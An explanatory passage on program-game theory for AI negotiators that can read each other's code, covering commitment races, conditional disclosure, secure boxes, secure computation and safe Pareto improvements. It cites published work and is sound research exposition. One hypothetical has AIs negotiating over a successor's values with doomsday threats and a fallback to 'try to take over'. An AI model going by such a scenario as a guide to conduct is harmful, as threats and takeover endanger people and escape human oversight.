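FairBot does better if yielding counts as cooperating. It yields only if it can prove that the rival yields, so a rival gets 3 by yielding and 0 by insisting. A rival that reads FairBot before choosing its own program will therefore yield. But if the rival insists anyway, FairBot gets 0 by carrying out its threat, while a representative that gave in would get 1. Carrying out the threat didn't lower FairBot's payoff in the border game.

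The rival can make the same kind of threat, and then both threats may have to be carried out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants whose users prefer different times for a meeting. In terms of the asteroid belt, each designer chooses between two programs:

- The fixed program always insists.
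- The flexible program yields to the fixed program and insists against everything else.

Suppose a designer thinks the other side will submit the flexible program with probability *r* and the fixed one otherwise. The fixed program then earns 4*r* on average. The flexible program earns 1 − *r*, because two flexible programs both insist and get 0. The fixed program is better whenever *r* is above 1/5. If both designers think the other is at least 25 percent likely to submit the flexible program, both submit the fixed one. Both then get 0 even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because a fixed program does the same thing whatever it reads.

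*Boomerang*, a proposed protocol for races to commit first, adds a delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on the others' decisions. Two sides that find that their demands clash could then back down. But an AI might not want to be this flexible, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, because a rival that can see the AI will withdraw clashing demands has a reason to demand more.

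### When the rival reveals nothing

A rival might read the representative's program while keeping its own program secret. FairBot then has no program to analyze, so it can't prove that the rival cooperates. It therefore defects.

In the border game, the rival can work this out in advance, so it defects too. Both get 0 instead of the 2 they would have gotten if the rival had disclosed a FairBot of its own. The rival's secrecy reduces both payoffs equally, and only the rival can end it.

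In the game over the asteroid belt, FairBot insists against a secretive rival. If the rival has read FairBot and is still free to choose, it does best by yielding, so the representative gets 4 and the rival 1. If the rival has already bound itself to insist, FairBot can't read that commitment and still insists, so they collide and both get 0.

A representative is easier to exploit if it guesses what the rival will do and chooses its best reply to that guess. It yields if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to insist. A rival with a reputation for stubbornness can read that guess, see that the representative is about to yield, and take 4 without disclosing anything.

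If neither side wants to open its code first, they could take turns. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar process for disarmament, in which players alternately give up some of their options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking its next one. AIs could do this by adding lines of code that rule out certain behavior. The sequence of steps must never give either side a reason to stop halfway, and some games have no such sequence.

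### Who gains when one side can read the other

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player, but not the other, can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what its opponent will do and then choose its best response.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the company is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, it takes everything, including the profit. If Alice can't check whether the company is honest, she doesn't hire it and nobody gains.

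Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, she does this five times in six and otherwise trusts the company blindly. The company cheats 7 percent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which Alice never hires the company.

A cheaper check would make the company cheat less, but Alice would check just as often. If the check cost $1,000, the company would cheat only 1 percent of the time, and Alice would still check five times in six. Her rate of checking has to make honesty and cheating equally profitable for the company, and the company's profits don't depend on what she pays the programmer.

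Kovařík and his coauthors prove that when distrust of the player being read is the only obstacle to cooperation, reading can make both players better off if it takes few enough resources. The proof assumes that when several replies are equally good for the reader, its choice among them never matters to the other player. The paper's other examples have different results. In the payoffs below, the reader's comes first.

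| Game | Without reading | With free reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the AI (thousands of dollars) | 0, 0 | 25, 25 |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Startup with a password | 100, 100 | No startup |

In the guessing game, the reader wins 1 from the other player if it names the same number and loses 1 otherwise. In any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, being read can hurt a player but never help them.

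In the commitment game, reading the other player's choice hurts the reader. If the reader doesn't read, the other player has one action that is best whatever the reader does, and the reader has a good reply to it. If the reader does read, the other player can do better by choosing its second action, because the reader will see this and adjust. The original result is still possible when reading is free, but not when someone pays the reader to read.

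The asteroid belt works the same way. If the rival always reads the representative's policy and then chooses its best response, the representative can insist and be sure that the rival will yield. But the representative loses this advantage if the rival has committed to insisting whatever it reads, and the two will then end up in conflict.

In the last game, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner wouldn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess means prison. But if he could read her mind, he would steal the money, so she would refuse to start the business and neither would earn anything. A representative also has secrets, such as encryption keys and the weak points of its defenses. A rival given all of the representative's code and data would get these secrets too.

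Openness can also end cooperation that depended on ignorance, as it does between two CupodBots. Critch and colleagues warn that the same could happen to institutions that get along mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal.

### Disclosing only to a committed partner

The representative can show some things and withhold others. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each program decide what to disclose after it has read what the other program is committed to do. They illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war.

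As in the earlier bargaining example, the representative and a rival dispute a region worth 1. This time the representative's secret is whether its fleet is strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. The rival thinks these are equally likely. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, so a strong representative accepts any share of at least 0.6 and a weak one accepts at least 0.2. The rival expects to get 0.4 if it offers 0.6 and 0.5 if it offers 0.2, so it offers 0.2, which leads to war if the fleet is strong.

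If a strong representative let the rival inspect its fleet to prevent the war, the inspectors would also find the fleet's weak point, which is in one of two places. If the rival attacked the right place, it would gain 0.1 and the representative would lose 0.3. If it attacked the wrong place, it would lose 0.2. The rival therefore won't attack on a guess, but it will if it knows where the weak point is. After an inspection, the representative would get an offer of 0.6 and then lose 0.3 to the attack, leaving it with 0.3. Fighting the war is worth 0.6 to it, so it does better by fighting.

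With conditional disclosure, the representative opens its fleet only to a program that is committed to leaving the weak point alone and to offering 0.65 if the fleet is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. If the fleet is strong, the representative gets 0.65 instead of 0.6 and the rival gets 0.35 instead of 0.2. If the fleet is weak, both get the same as they would without disclosure.

Before the representative discloses any secret, the rival can check the conditions for disclosure and what the representative will do afterwards. If the rival's program meets the conditions, the rival can then inspect the fleet. If it doesn't, the rival learns nothing about the fleet from the refusal, because a weak representative would refuse in the same way.

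DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting. It covers every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could get if the others punished it without revealing their secrets. Their first construction works only between programs on an agreed list. To cooperate with other programs, each side would first have to see the other disclose, so both could wait forever. They solve this as grounded FairBot does, by having the program disclose and do its part unconditionally with a small probability *e*.

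This makes the program slightly exploitable. A cheater can gain at most (1 − *e*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of it when *e* is 0.01. The program may also occasionally reveal its secret to a cheater. That risk may be acceptable when the secret is a price or a preference, but not when it is a weak point whose discovery would be fatal.

### Revealing only a verdict

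Conditional disclosure doesn't help if the secret is visible in the code that the rival reads to check the conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest that the AIs put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other completely but can't act outside the box. They work out what each side's commitments imply and report only the resulting actions and whatever information the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

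A stricter version, sometimes called a negotiation box, releases only the agreed terms or the fact that there is no agreement. Each side sends in a delegate that knows its side's true position, and both sides destroy the box afterwards. Unlike the negotiator programs described earlier, which have to be simple enough for the other side to read safely, a delegate can carry all its sender's secrets, because whatever the other delegate learns stays in the box.

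The rival's delegate can verify nearly everything about the representative's copy inside such a box, but the rival itself learns only the result. It has to trust that the box is sealed, that the copy matches the AI that is running, and that the representative will carry out the verdict. The two sides could build the box together, but a single leak would expose both of them completely.

#### Secure computation

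Cryptography can replace the box with a protocol. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to anyone. Suppose three AIs want to know how many warships they have in total:

1. Each AI splits its own number into three random pieces that add up to it. An AI with 12 ships might use 50, −70 and 32.
2. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.
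3. Each AI adds up the three pieces it now holds and announces the sum.
4. The three sums add up to the total number of ships.

No AI can work out another's number from the pieces it receives. More elaborate protocols can carry out any computation this way, including a check of whether two sides' terms overlap. The rival takes part in the computation, so it doesn't have to trust a machine that the representative owns. But basic protocols don't check whether the numbers are true, so an AI with 12 ships could enter 5. The copies in a secure box could catch this lie by reading the code and records behind the number. A protocol could catch it only by processing that evidence too, which would take far more computation.

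#### What a verdict gives away

A protocol that discloses only its result can still reveal a secret. Suppose the representative will accept any share of at least 0.40, the rival will offer at most 0.54, and the protocol picks the midpoint, 0.47. The rival knows its own limit, so it can calculate the representative's exactly. If the protocol instead picks a random share between the two limits, the rival learns only that the representative's limit is at most 0.47 from a result of 0.47.

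Repeated attempts are more dangerous. If the protocol reports only whether a deal is possible, the rival can enter 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers would locate the representative's limit to within a thousandth of the region. The two sides can prevent this by allowing only one attempt, or by agreeing beforehand to be bound by any deal the protocol finds, so that a false offer might commit the rival to a bad bargain.

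### Making failure less costly

If the verdict is that no deal is possible, the two sides may still end up in a destructive conflict. A better policy would have a fallback, but it is difficult to make readable programs move from one goal to the next.

Critch and his coauthors illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that has a third action, encroaching, which is worse than defecting. Each step from cooperating to defecting to encroaching adds 1 to a player's payoff and subtracts 2 from its opponent's. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and two encroachers get 0. A sensible program would try for mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, and encroach only as a last resort. In 2022, they listed as an open problem how to build such a program with limited proof searches. The search for a proof of mutual defection has to start from the fact that the search for a proof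 of mutual cooperation failed, and it can be very hard to prove things about failed searches.

A safe Pareto improvement can add a fallback without changing what either side demands. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with, and sometimes leaves them better off. The parties therefore don't have to agree on what would be fair.

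The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands 50 percent of the say over those values, whatever happens. B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so the device goes off. The AIs could instead submit programs that work as follows:

1. If the other program has no such fallback, act exactly as before.
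2. If it does, make the same demand as before, 50 percent for A and 80 percent for B.
3. If the demands clash, propose that both sides try to take over without using doomsday devices.
4. If both programs propose this, do it.

Neither AI has lowered its demand, and they still end up in conflict, but somebody can survive it. With other fallbacks, the two sides could avoid fighting altogether, such as by simulating the war and honoring the result, or by holding a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would.

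#### How generous the fallback can be

A generous fallback can make both sides more stubborn. In the game over the asteroid belt, suppose a collision leads to a fallback worth 2 to each side instead of 0. Then, whatever the other side does, each side does better by insisting than by yielding, so both insist and get 2 instead of the 3 they could have had.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to accept a fallback that gives everyone at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1, which is what a player gets by giving in completely. Both sides could get it from a lottery in which they both yield with probability 1/3 and collide otherwise. The proof assumes that the sides choose their programs independently and that neither expects the other to punish it for offering a fallback.

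Even this modest fallback removes the rival's penalty for insisting. If the representative insists, the rival gets 1 whether it yields or insists. If the representative yields, the rival gets 4 by insisting and 3 by yielding. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the program in the 2024 paper can be exploited in this way because its offer is unconditional. The group expects a conditional offer to solve the problem but hasn't yet confirmed that it does.

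One natural condition is that the rival demands no more than it would from a representative without a fallback. The representative can check this if it can read how the rival's program responds to both kinds of opponent, and the rival can check the representative in the same way. But the code doesn't show how the designers chose the demand. They might have made the program demand 60 percent from both kinds of opponent because they expected a fallback to protect them, and would have chosen only 50 percent if they had known there would be none.

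#### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements don't require either side to read the other's code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for promises that others can check by watching what the players do. The players first play a token game in which they only announce moves, having already promised what they will really do after each pair of announcements.

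*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its version of chicken, each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

| Announcements (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the token game | What the players really do |
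|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays it 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The token game is therefore the original game on a different scale, so the players have no reason to announce different moves from the ones they would have made in the original. Whatever moves they announce, neither player is worse off and at least one is better off. This assumes that players play two games with the same structure the same way.

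The method needs some unused source of gains, such as player 2's option to concede, and the asteroid belt game has none. When both sides yield, they already get the largest possible total, 6, and no rescaled version of the game improves any outcome without making another worse.

To check that the representative is keeping its promise, a rival needs to see only the announcements, the moves, the payments and a random number that neither side can control. It doesn't need to know anything about the representative's code, weights or values. But the rival finds out about a broken promise only after the fact, so it still needs a bond or some other deterrent.
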